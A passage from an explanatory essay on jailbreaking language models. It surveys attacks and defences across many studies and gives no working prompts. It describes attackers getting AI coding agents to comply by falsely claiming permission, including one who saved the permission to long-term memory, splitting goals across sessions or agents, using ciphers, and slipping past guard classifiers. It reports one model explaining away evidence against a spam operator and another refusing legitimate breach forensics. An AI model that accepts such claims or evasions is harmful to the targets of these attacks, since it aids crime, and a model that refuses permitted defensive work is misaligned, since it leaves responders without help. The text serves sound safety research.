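Few of the other principles would justify an answer even if the user were telling the truth. Praise and time pressure don't make it safer to give out instructions for making a regulated drug. In the restaurant example, the payoffs stay at (3, −4) and only the weights change. Authority is the closest to an exception, since a qualified chemist might have a lawful use for the answer. Most of the Wharton results are therefore more like the poems than the new cook. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text how people respond to such appeals, and that training on human feedback then rewards them for being agreeable.

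### Claims of permission

A claim of permission can change the right answer if it is true. A security tester can legally try to break into a company's computers if the company has agreed, but running the same commands without its agreement is a crime.

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, published an analysis of real attackers' conversations with AI models. The attackers had accidentally left the logs exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). They had used coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

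Talos found that the attackers usually just said they were allowed to do what they were asking for, and the models complied. It found no elaborate codes or tricks. Some attackers claimed to own the computers involved. Others said they were taking part in a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. One attacker saved a general permission in the model's long-term memory, so that it applied to every later session.

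These logs are better evidence of what attackers type than a laboratory test is, but we can't tell from them how often a false claim works. Talos saw only the attackers who were careless with their logs, and it doesn't report how many requests they made or how many were refused.

In one case, an operator planned to send misleading "account update" emails to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never joined the operator's website. The operator replied that they were former users, and the model withdrew its objection. The names of the address lists suggested that they came from other companies, but the model proposed an innocent explanation that the operator hadn't offered. Elsewhere, the operator had described the lists as coming from separate outside audiences.

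Some models required evidence. One would not test a company's systems without a link to the bug bounty scheme or a written agreement. Another would run checks that only read data but would not change anything on a live system, even under a bug bounty. This is sensible because it limits the damage if the user is lying. In another case, the model began to object only after it had delivered a working version of an attack tool.

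Some of the claims were probably true. One user gave the model a detailed list of the systems and types of test that a private bug bounty covered. The user catalogued more than 40 possible flaws with the model's help, and Talos judged the work legitimate. Talos couldn't tell whether other users had a client's permission or had made it up to get past the guardrails. If the logs weren't enough for investigators to settle this, a single prompt often won't be enough for a model.

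Refusing everyone who claims permission would also do harm. Cisco Talos reported that when attackers broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data from the breach, which delayed the company's response. The request probably looked like an attacker's because it contained an attacker's material, but helping was the right answer in this context.

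### A goal spread over several turns

Context can also turn a harmless question into one that a chatbot should refuse. Suppose the sauce has six ingredients and a customer asks about one at a time. Each question alone has payoffs of (1, −0.5), so with equal weights it scores 0.25 and the chatbot answers. All six answers together reveal the recipe, so the owner loses 10 rather than 6 × 0.5 = 3. Treated as a single request, the six questions have payoffs of (6, −10) and score −2, so the chatbot should refuse.

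In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time and multi-turn attacks between 7.9% and 88.3%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), which describes a sharp rise for every model.

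But some models did better in conversation. The news site DIGIT reports these results from the same study:

| Model | Success in conversation compared with single prompts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.25 points higher |
| Nova 2 Lite | 26.16 points lower (7.89% against 34.05%) |
| Nova Lite | 34.74 points lower |

For eight of the 15 models, the gap was more than 15 points in one direction or the other. If Conley and Chang divided the conversations evenly, each model had only about 95, so a small gap could be due to chance, but the gaps in the table are too large for that. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports that in an earlier Cisco test of open models, attacks made through conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, with success rates as high as 92.78%.

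These figures don't measure the effect of spreading a goal over several turns alone. Cisco's multi-turn attacks also used role-play, misleading context and new wordings after a refusal, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each new wording gives the attacker another try. Even if earlier turns had no effect on later ones, five tries with a 10% chance each would succeed at least once about 41% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's higher rate could come from the extra tries, the gradual build-up of context or both.

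Extra tries can't explain why the attacks did worse against the Nova models in conversation. The requests in the two tests may have differed in difficulty, or these models may become more cautious once a conversation contains suspicious turns. The second explanation would fit Wolf and colleagues' theory that a model's own refusals make further good behaviour more likely. A fairer test would use the same goals in both settings and give the single-prompt attacker as many tries as the conversational attacker.

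Checking a whole conversation would help the restaurant only if the customer asked all six questions in it. The attackers Cisco Talos studied often split risky work between sessions and files. One hacking toolkit divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected. As with a claim of permission, the text each agent received didn't include the facts that would have changed the right answer.

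### Ambiguous policies and extra reasoning

An attacker may not need to lie or split up a request if the developer's policy is unclear. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether models resist attacks better when they reason for longer before answering. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning by two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without extra training against the attacks.

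Longer reasoning worked well on tasks with one clearly right answer. In one such task, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker had filled with misleading text. At any given attack strength, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

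The researchers also used another language model to attack the two models with rewritten versions of harmful requests. The attacker had up to 25 tries and could use each failure to improve the next attempt. It usually succeeded within a few tries, and there was little evidence that longer reasoning helped the models resist. Longer reasoning did help when the same attacker tried to make them break an unambiguous rule.

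Zaremba and colleagues blame the ambiguity of the policy. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent and asked for general information that has both good and bad uses. OpenAI's policy may allow an answer to the reworded question, but the judge compared the reply with the original request and counted the attack as a success. In a related test, the judge counted a general description of how people plagiarise as a violation, although the researchers saw nothing illegal in it. On this reading, some of the recorded jailbreaks were correct answers to altered questions. The same doubt applies when researchers rewrite requests to remove alarming keywords.

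The researchers compare the policy to a law and the model to a judge. More time to think can help a judge apply a clear law, but it doesn't close a loophole in the law.

Extra reasoning therefore helped less where the policy was ambiguous, but the tasks also differed in subject and in how the researchers defined success. Longer reasoning did help in two further tests, which used OpenAI's ordinary content policies. One combined 35 ready-made jailbreaks with 60 requests that broke the policies. The models resisted better almost every time the researchers increased the reasoning.

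In the other, 40 people attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, then tested each level with prompts from the others.

| Level of reasoning | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
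| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

With only 20 successes per level, the differences between the middle levels mean little, but the highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest. Together, the tests suggest that reasoning helps a model recognise a disguised request that breaks its policy, but helps much less when the attacker can change the request until the policy no longer clearly forbids it.

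*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes instead that extra reasoning protects a model more the closer the parts of an attacked input are to its training data. If so, reasoning could help less with strange inputs, however clear the policy is. The hypothesis doesn't easily explain OpenAI's result, because the rewritten requests read like ordinary questions. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that small open models also resist attacks better with more reasoning. But more reasoning made them less resistant when the intermediate reasoning steps were accessible.

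In the Wharton experiments, persuasion worked even though all three models had reasoning switched on. Sometimes a model's reasoning even included a remark that the user was trying to flatter it. A preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), had found a larger effect on GPT-4o mini, an older model without reasoning. Persuasion raised its compliance from about 33% to 72%. But the request in that study was milder, for an insult, and Meincke and colleagues didn't test the newer models with reasoning switched off. The smaller effect in 2026 could therefore come from the reasoning, the request or other differences between the models.

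### Correct reasoning from false premises

A deceived chatbot may have reasoned correctly from false premises, which is one objection to calling every successful lie a model error. If the rival were the new cook, the chatbot would be right to hand over the recipe. If the chatbot had no evidence against the claim and couldn't check it, it is hard to say what else it should have concluded.

The decision model shows when this defence works. Let p be the chance that a person who claims to be the cook is telling the truth. The average payoff for secrecy is then −1 × p − 4 × (1 − p) = 3p − 4. With equal weights, the score for answering is

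0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (3p − 4) = 1.5p − 0.5,

which is above zero when p is greater than 1/3. If half the people who make the claim are honest, the chatbot should answer, even though half the recipes it hands out will go to rivals. But if rivals learn that the claim works, more of them will make it. Once fewer than a third of the claims are true, the chatbot should refuse, although the prompts look exactly as they did before.

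The defence is weaker when the chatbot has evidence against the claim. In the email case from the Talos logs, the names of the lists were a reason to doubt the operator, but the model explained them away, so its mistake came from poor reasoning as well as a false premise.

The reply to the objection is that the guardrail has still failed, because it was meant to keep the recipe from rivals and a rival now has it. Similarly, a bank clerk who accepts a perfect forgery may have followed every rule, but the bank has still lost the money. Under the formal definition, a jailbreak has occurred if the output breaks the developer's policy, however sensible the model's reasons were.

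Whether this is a jailbreak therefore depends on the wording of the owner's policy. If the policy is to give the recipe only to staff, the rival has jailbroken the chatbot. If the policy is to give it to anyone who plausibly claims to be staff, the chatbot has followed the policy, and the owner needs a better one.

The objection is about the model's reasoning and the reply is about the whole system, so both can be right. But a successful lie of this kind still differs from an adversarial example. An altered picture of a stop sign has a correct label that a better classifier could find from the picture alone. The cook and the rival can send exactly the same prompt, so no classifier that reads only the prompt can tell them apart. The restaurant would need information from outside the conversation, such as a staff login.

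## Does protection against one kind of attack work against the others?

Most attacks leave traces in the text, such as a meaningless suffix or a coded request, though a false claim about who is asking may not. Developers have built defences to catch these traces. If all attacks were forms of the same phenomenon, a defence against one kind should also help against the others.

A defence's success or failure against different attacks is limited evidence of whether they share a cause. The defence may stop many kinds of attack simply because it refuses so many requests, and a filter may catch one disguise but miss another even when both exploit the same weakness in the model behind it. If several different defences often failed against the same attacks, that would be better evidence of a common cause.

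### Filters for unnatural text

The simplest defence against meaningless suffixes is a perplexity filter. It uses a language model to measure how predictable a prompt is, and blocks prompts that are too surprising. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)].

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Suppose a customer's question about the sauce has 12 tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, and the customer adds a suffix of 20 tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt is then

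20^(12/32) × 10,000^(20/32) ≈ 970,

and a filter with a threshold of 200 blocks it. The same question inside a cheerful story about a family dinner might have a perplexity of 15, so the filter lets it through.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* (2024) describes these filters as an established defence, but notes that many jailbreak methods already favour fluent text and that a neural network used to calculate perplexity can itself be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. The paper proposes a simpler calculation, based on how often short sequences of words occur in ordinary text. Researchers could use it to set a limit on attacks, much as ε limits the changes to a picture.

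Text can look like gibberish to a person and still be predictable to a language model. The Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of prompts from 28 jailbreaks. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to have lower perplexity (rank correlation −0.50), partly because some ciphers repeat the same few symbols. A filter that blocks high-perplexity text could therefore miss a long coded request and block a harmless list of product codes.

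### Rewording the prompt

Having another model paraphrase each prompt removes an adversarial suffix but leaves a persuasive story intact. A looser paraphrase could drop the story's false claims, but it would also drop true details that the answer depends on, such as a customer's nut allergy.

Randomized smoothing is a related defence. The system makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and goes with the majority of the chatbot's responses. If the changes break an attack in a share q of the copies, the chance that at least three of five copies get a refusal is

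10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

If the changes break a suffix in 70% of copies, the system refuses 84% of the time. A story still makes sense with a few letters wrong, so suppose the changes break it in only 10% of copies. The system then refuses less than 1% of the time, compared with 10% if it used a single altered copy. In this example, the vote helps block the suffix but makes the story more likely to get through.

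### Training on attacks

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by including them in its training. For an image classifier f with weights θ, the developer looks for the weights that minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where y is the correct label and L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. At each step, a search finds the most damaging small change to a picture, and the developer then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. The training covers only changes within ε, and only as well as the search can find them.

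Chatbot prompts have no natural equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker can change an input, so someone has to decide which attacks to include in training. Training on adversarial suffixes gives the model no examples of requests in Welsh, and training on old suffixes may not protect it against new ones.

Another approach, called circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content. This defense should depend less on how the attacker disguised the request, because every successful attack has to produce harmful content.

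### Guard models

Anthropic introduced guard models called Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in 2026. These classifiers use a written set of rules, the constitution, that defines what to block. The deployed classifier that Zhu and colleagues tested judges the prompt and the reply together. This can help when an attacker disguises only one of them, because a disguised prompt may still produce a recognisably harmful reply.

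Zhu and colleagues report that classifiers like these have become the main safeguard in commercial systems, after proving more effective in extensive testing than perplexity filters, smoothing or safety training. They can still miss requests that the larger model they guard can decode, and they don't all protect against the same attacks.

### Five defences against thirteen attacks

Xu and colleagues compared five defences on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured how much each defence reduced an attack's success rate:

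ν = (α − α_d) / α,

where α is the success rate without the defence and α_d is the rate with it. If a defence cuts the rate from 40% to 10%, ν is 75%.

The table gives their results for three of the defences and nine of the 13 attacks. Llama Guard reads the text, while the activation filter is a classifier that uses a language model's internal activations as the model processes the prompt. In each cell, the first figure is for Mistral and the second for Llama 3.

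| Kind of attack | Llama Guard | Activation filter | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for text that makes the model begin by agreeing | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 90% / 90% |
| Small changes to the surface of the text | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 91% |
| Variations on ready-made templates | 98% / 96% | 99% / 100% | 97% / 87% |
| Ciphers | 90% / 22% | 100% / 100% | 60% / 100% |
| Translation into other languages | 87% / 72% | 20% / 49% | 86% / 78% |
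| Request hidden inside another task | 59% / 27% | 99% / 100% | 69% / 61% |
| Persuasion | 33% / 36% | 100% / 100% | 68% / 96% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 25% / 0% | 96% / 97% | 47% / 76% |
| Conversation over several turns | 21% / 52% | 32% / 46% | 63% / 24% |

Llama Guard did well against most text that was scrambled or found by automated search. It also stopped nearly all the attacks based on ready-made templates, which people can read easily, so readability alone doesn't explain what it misses. It did worst against conversations and against persuasive or rewritten requests, where another language model writes new wording each time. This fits Golchin and Wetter's finding that models often answer a harmful request once someone removes its alarming language.

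The activation filter stopped at least 96% of otherwise successful attempts for 11 of the 13 attacks. This is some evidence that very different attacks leave a common trace inside a model. But the filter did poorly against translation attacks, which Llama Guard handled better, and neither filter was reliable against conversation-based attacks.

Llama Guard can stop similar shares of successful attacks and still leave very different success rates. On Llama 3, it stopped 22% of the successful ciphers, which lowered their success rate from 20.5% to about 16%. On Mistral, it stopped a quarter of the successful rewriting attacks, but rewriting still succeeded about 60% of the time.

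If the attacks all exploited one weakness and differed mainly in strength, those that were hard for Llama Guard to stop should also be hard for circuit breaking to stop. Across all 13 attacks, the rank correlation between how well the two defences stopped them is about 0.7 on Mistral, which fits this idea, but about zero on Llama 3. The difficulty of stopping an attack on Mistral therefore did not depend only on the attack.

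The two remaining defences varied even more. A safety reminder in the system prompt stopped 62% to 100% of otherwise successful attacks on Llama 3, but 0% to 78% on Mistral. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's weaker safety training, which leaves less for the reminder to reinforce. A program that rewrites replies gave anywhere from almost no protection to almost complete protection on both models. It also added about 30 seconds, compared with less than one second for Llama Guard.

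Xu and colleagues found that most of the defences did little harm to the models' performance on maths and logic. But few maths problems look like harmful requests, so this is a weak test of over-refusal.

In their set-up, attacks that revise prompts can use feedback from the guarded system, which may be one reason Llama Guard did so badly against rewriting. In the competition Nasr and colleagues described, attackers who could adapt also beat every selected defence.

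### Two predictions about defences

These results roughly test the predictions in *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*. Pfau expected rewording and filtering inputs to help against many cognition attacks, such as automatically found strings and encoded requests, but not against generalization attacks, which exploit cases that training left open. Persuasive prompts seem closer to generalization attacks.

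Llama Guard's results mostly fit this pattern. Among attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, it stopped 99% to 100% of the search attacks but only about a third of the persuasion attacks. Cipher attacks fit the pattern on Mistral but not on Llama 3, where Llama Guard stopped just 22% of them.

The activation filter's results don't fit Pfau's prediction, because it also stopped all the persuasion attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The prediction seems to hold for some filters and not others, depending on what they measure. A perplexity filter can't flag a well-written lie, but a filter that detects the subject or purpose of a request may block it even if the story is persuasive. None of the five defences reworded prompts, so these results don't test that half of the prediction.

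His other prediction is about training. As models become more capable, he expects more ordinary data to bring steady improvement against generalization attacks, with a less clear effect on cognition attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) offers some support. It finds that an attack's success rate against a given model follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap in capability between attacker and target. A simple curve of this kind is

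success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)),

where g is the attacker's capability minus the target's, on a suitable scale. When the two are equal, the attacker succeeds half the time. If the target pulls ahead by 2 units, the rate falls to 12%, and at 4 units it falls to 2%.

The paper forecasts that attackers who don't improve, such as people, will become less effective as models improve. People mostly attack with readable text, so this roughly matches the steady improvement Pfau expected. However, attackers can also use better models, in which case the gap between them and the models they target may stay the same.

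The success rates that Xu and colleagues measured without added defences follow a less regular pattern. The second column gives the range for four older or smaller models: GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Kind of attack | Four older or smaller models | Qwen2.5-Max | DeepSeek-V3 | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 91–97% | 0% | 99% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 95% |
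| Persuasion | 39–75% | 61.5% | 63.5% | 10% | 15% | 33.5% | 66% |
| Hidden in another task | 66–91% | 0% | 86.5% | 68.5% | 79.5% | 27% | 81% |
| Conversation | 68–79.5% | 73% | 69.5% | 53% | 35.5% | 25% | 64.5% |

Greater capability alone did not protect models from attacks that used persuasion or conversation. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B are far larger than the 7-billion-parameter models but were about as easy to break. o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were much harder to break. Xu and colleagues suggest that this resistance came from teaching models to reason about safety rules, testing them extensively and combining several protections.

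The search attack almost completely stopped working on four of the newer models, which seems to contradict Pfau's expectation that cognition attacks would be the uncertain case. But those four are available only through their companies' services, while the two on which it still worked are open. This kind of search relies on information such as how likely the model's reply is to begin with agreement, which a company can withhold. The attack may therefore have failed because the attacker had less information, not because the models had become more robust.

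Pfau's prediction about training is still largely untested. A proper test would compare versions of one model that differ only in how much safety training they received.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Jailbreak Foundry*, testing models without added defences. Their system uses AI agents to turn papers about jailbreaks into working code, taking 28 minutes per attack on average. They reproduced 30 attacks and repeated the published tests, getting success rates that differed from the originals by 5.7 percentage points on average and 20 at most. They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using requests from AdvBench and the same judge, GPT-4o, throughout.

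The same model could be very strong against one attack and very weak against another:

| Model | Average success rate | Variation between attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | At least 50% for every attack |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% for six attacks, up to 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% for 15 attacks, up to 82% |

Two of the 30 attacks tried on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, succeeded 82% and 51% of the time. Both disguise the purpose of the request. The other 28 succeeded about 5% of the time on average, so the model would look very safe in most tests.

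Fang and colleagues recommend testing defences with a small but varied set of attacks. Three attacks picked at random from the 30 would miss both serious ones about 81% of the time, and even ten would miss both 44% of the time.

Fang and colleagues also grouped the attacks by how they package a request. Attacks that use a structured format, such as code or a specification, had the highest average success rate, at 66.0%. These attacks succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 but 2.1% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that companies train commercial assistants to handle code and structured requests reliably, which gives attackers more to exploit. In the terms of *Jailbroken*, this would be a case of competing objectives.

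If all the attacks tested one kind of robustness, a model that was safer against one group should usually be safer against the others. Attacks that revise a prompt after each response succeeded much less often on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-4 (26.8% compared with 71.5%), but attacks that generate many versions of a prompt and keep the best succeeded slightly more often (50.9% compared with 45.0%). One unusually effective method accounts for this reversal. The second group contains only five attacks, and two are versions of that method, which succeeded 90% and 94% of the time on GPT-5.1. The other three averaged about 24%.

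The choice of attacks also affects which models look weak. Almost all the original papers reported results on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and researchers are more likely to publish an attack that worked. GPT-4o's average of 74.5% may be high partly because researchers had tuned many of the attacks on it and its developers had never seen them.

This unevenness is strong evidence that protection against one attack often fails against others, even without an added filter. It is weaker evidence that the attacks have different causes. In the adversarial-example view, each attack is a different way to search for a bypass, so a model may resist 15 attacks and still have bypasses that a sixteenth would find.

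### What a jailbreak costs the model

A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues measured it for 28 jailbreaks: 19 used ciphers and 9 used other methods, such as role-play or suffixes. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards.

They applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly on biology, and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the plain questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The relative loss is

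1 − accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the absolute loss is 20 percentage points and the relative loss is 25%.

Averaged over the benchmarks and jailbreaks, the relative loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. The absolute losses were 20.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
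|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss comes from CloningScenarios. Its relative loss on the other four benchmarks averages only 3.5%. Judging by the scores, CloningScenarios appears to have just 33 questions, so the overall figure depends heavily on a small test. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

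Multiple-choice questions can understate the tax because random guessing gets some answers right. If guessing scores 25% on GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 fell from 39.6 points above guessing to 14.1. That is a 64% loss, compared with 39% if the raw scores are used.

Ciphers reduced performance most in the weaker models. A model has to decode a coded question before it can answer it, and Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could read some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce performance more (a rank correlation of 0.69). Jailbreaks without ciphers had a far smaller effect on Sonnet 4 and more capable models, and suffixes had almost no effect on any model's performance.

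A more capable model can therefore be easier to exploit with a cipher even if its safety training is no weaker. Wei and colleagues had argued that new abilities create new gaps in safety training. The tax matters too, because a cipher that produced useless answers on one model may produce good ones on the next.

Jailbreaks can reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, nine of the jailbreaks cut an AI agent's score on biology research tasks by 40% on average. The agent used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals, and it often reverted to plain text when it was supposed to use a cipher, so the result may not apply to a more careful attack.

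Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models. Their 7.7% figure is the average loss across a varied set of jailbreaks, most of which no longer get past Anthropic's deployed classifiers, so it doesn't measure the loss from attacks that currently work. The researchers also assume that losses on harmless questions predict losses on harmful ones.

### Getting past the filter and steering the model

To compare how often the jailbreaks work with how much they reduce a model's ability, Zhu and colleagues ran them on 25 harmful biology prompts against the Constitutional Classifier protecting three Claude models. Some complicated ciphers got past the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. An automated attack aimed at the classifier got past it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced each model's ability by less than 5%.

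Evading a filter and steering a model can be separate tasks. A cipher hides the request from the classifier, but the model then has to decode it. An attack that exploits only the classifier can leave the request in a form the model processes normally.

Zhu and colleagues counted any exchange that the classifier didn't block, which could include a refusal, so these figures aren't jailbreak success rates. With only 25 prompts, a result of 100% is consistent with a true rate of about 88%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

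An attack on a guarded chatbot may have to both fool a classifier that screens prompts and get the model to comply, and a defence that makes one of these harder may do nothing about the other. Retraining the model to refuse more often wouldn't correct the classifier's mistake. If a prompt still gets past a better classifier, the model will respond to it as it did before. Whether bypasses are one phenomenon therefore depends partly on whether we compare whole attacks or the separate problems each attack has to solve.

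### Tries, settings and success rates

Two critiques from 2026 cast doubt on how well attack success rates support such comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the number of tries matters. On the open model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded for 64% of requests, compared with 32% for a science-fiction template. But the rewriting attack ran five separate searches for each request, while the template got one response.

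They then allowed the template attack five responses and limited the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds. The template now succeeded for 66% of requests and rewriting for 16%, which reversed the ranking without any change to the model. Because they changed both the number of searches and the number of responses, we can't tell how much each mattered.

Another test used no attack. Llama 2 7B received the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, in their original wording and with ordinary settings. Every request got at least one response without a stock refusal phrase. A language model using the StrongREJECT guide counted 50% of the requests as successes, compared with none when each request was sent only once.

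Some of these successes may be judging errors. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as harmful, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless responses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. However, an informal check by hand gave a true success rate of about 42% of requests, so such errors probably don't explain most of the result.

A defence also looks less effective when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time and a filter reduces this to 1%. By the measure Xu and colleagues used, the filter has stopped 90% of successes. But if the attacker can make 100 independent tries at each request, the chance of at least one success falls only from nearly 100% to 63%. The attacks in their study also used very different amounts of computation, with the heaviest using about 500 times as many tokens as the lightest on Llama 3.

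The other critique concerns settings. Most attacks have several, such as which template to use or how many rounds to allow, and papers often report only the best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional figures. Their Variant Sensitivity Measure shows how far the best setting is from the average:

VSM = (best success rate − average success rate) / best success rate.

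Their union coverage is the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeded. They tested two attacks on small open models, using 100 harmful requests:

| Attack and model | Settings | Best | Average | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewriting, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Cipher taught by examples, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
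| Cipher taught by examples, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

Maple and colleagues compare the success rate of the best single setting with the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded, and interpret the gap as evidence that different settings work on different requests. Extra tries alone could produce much of that gap. If 36 tries each had an independent 2.7% chance of success on every request, at least one would succeed for about 63% of requests, more than the 43% observed on Llama 3.1 8B. Running the best setting 36 times would give a fairer comparison.

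Both critiques apply to *Jailbreak Foundry*. Fang and colleagues ran each attack with its original paper's settings, which researchers had usually chosen for a GPT model. When an attack succeeds 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 and never on GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-120B may be immune, or the attack may need different settings. Testing only one setting can be misleading. On Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of the cipher's 36 settings never worked, but an attacker who tried them all would have got past the guardrails on 43 of the 100 requests.
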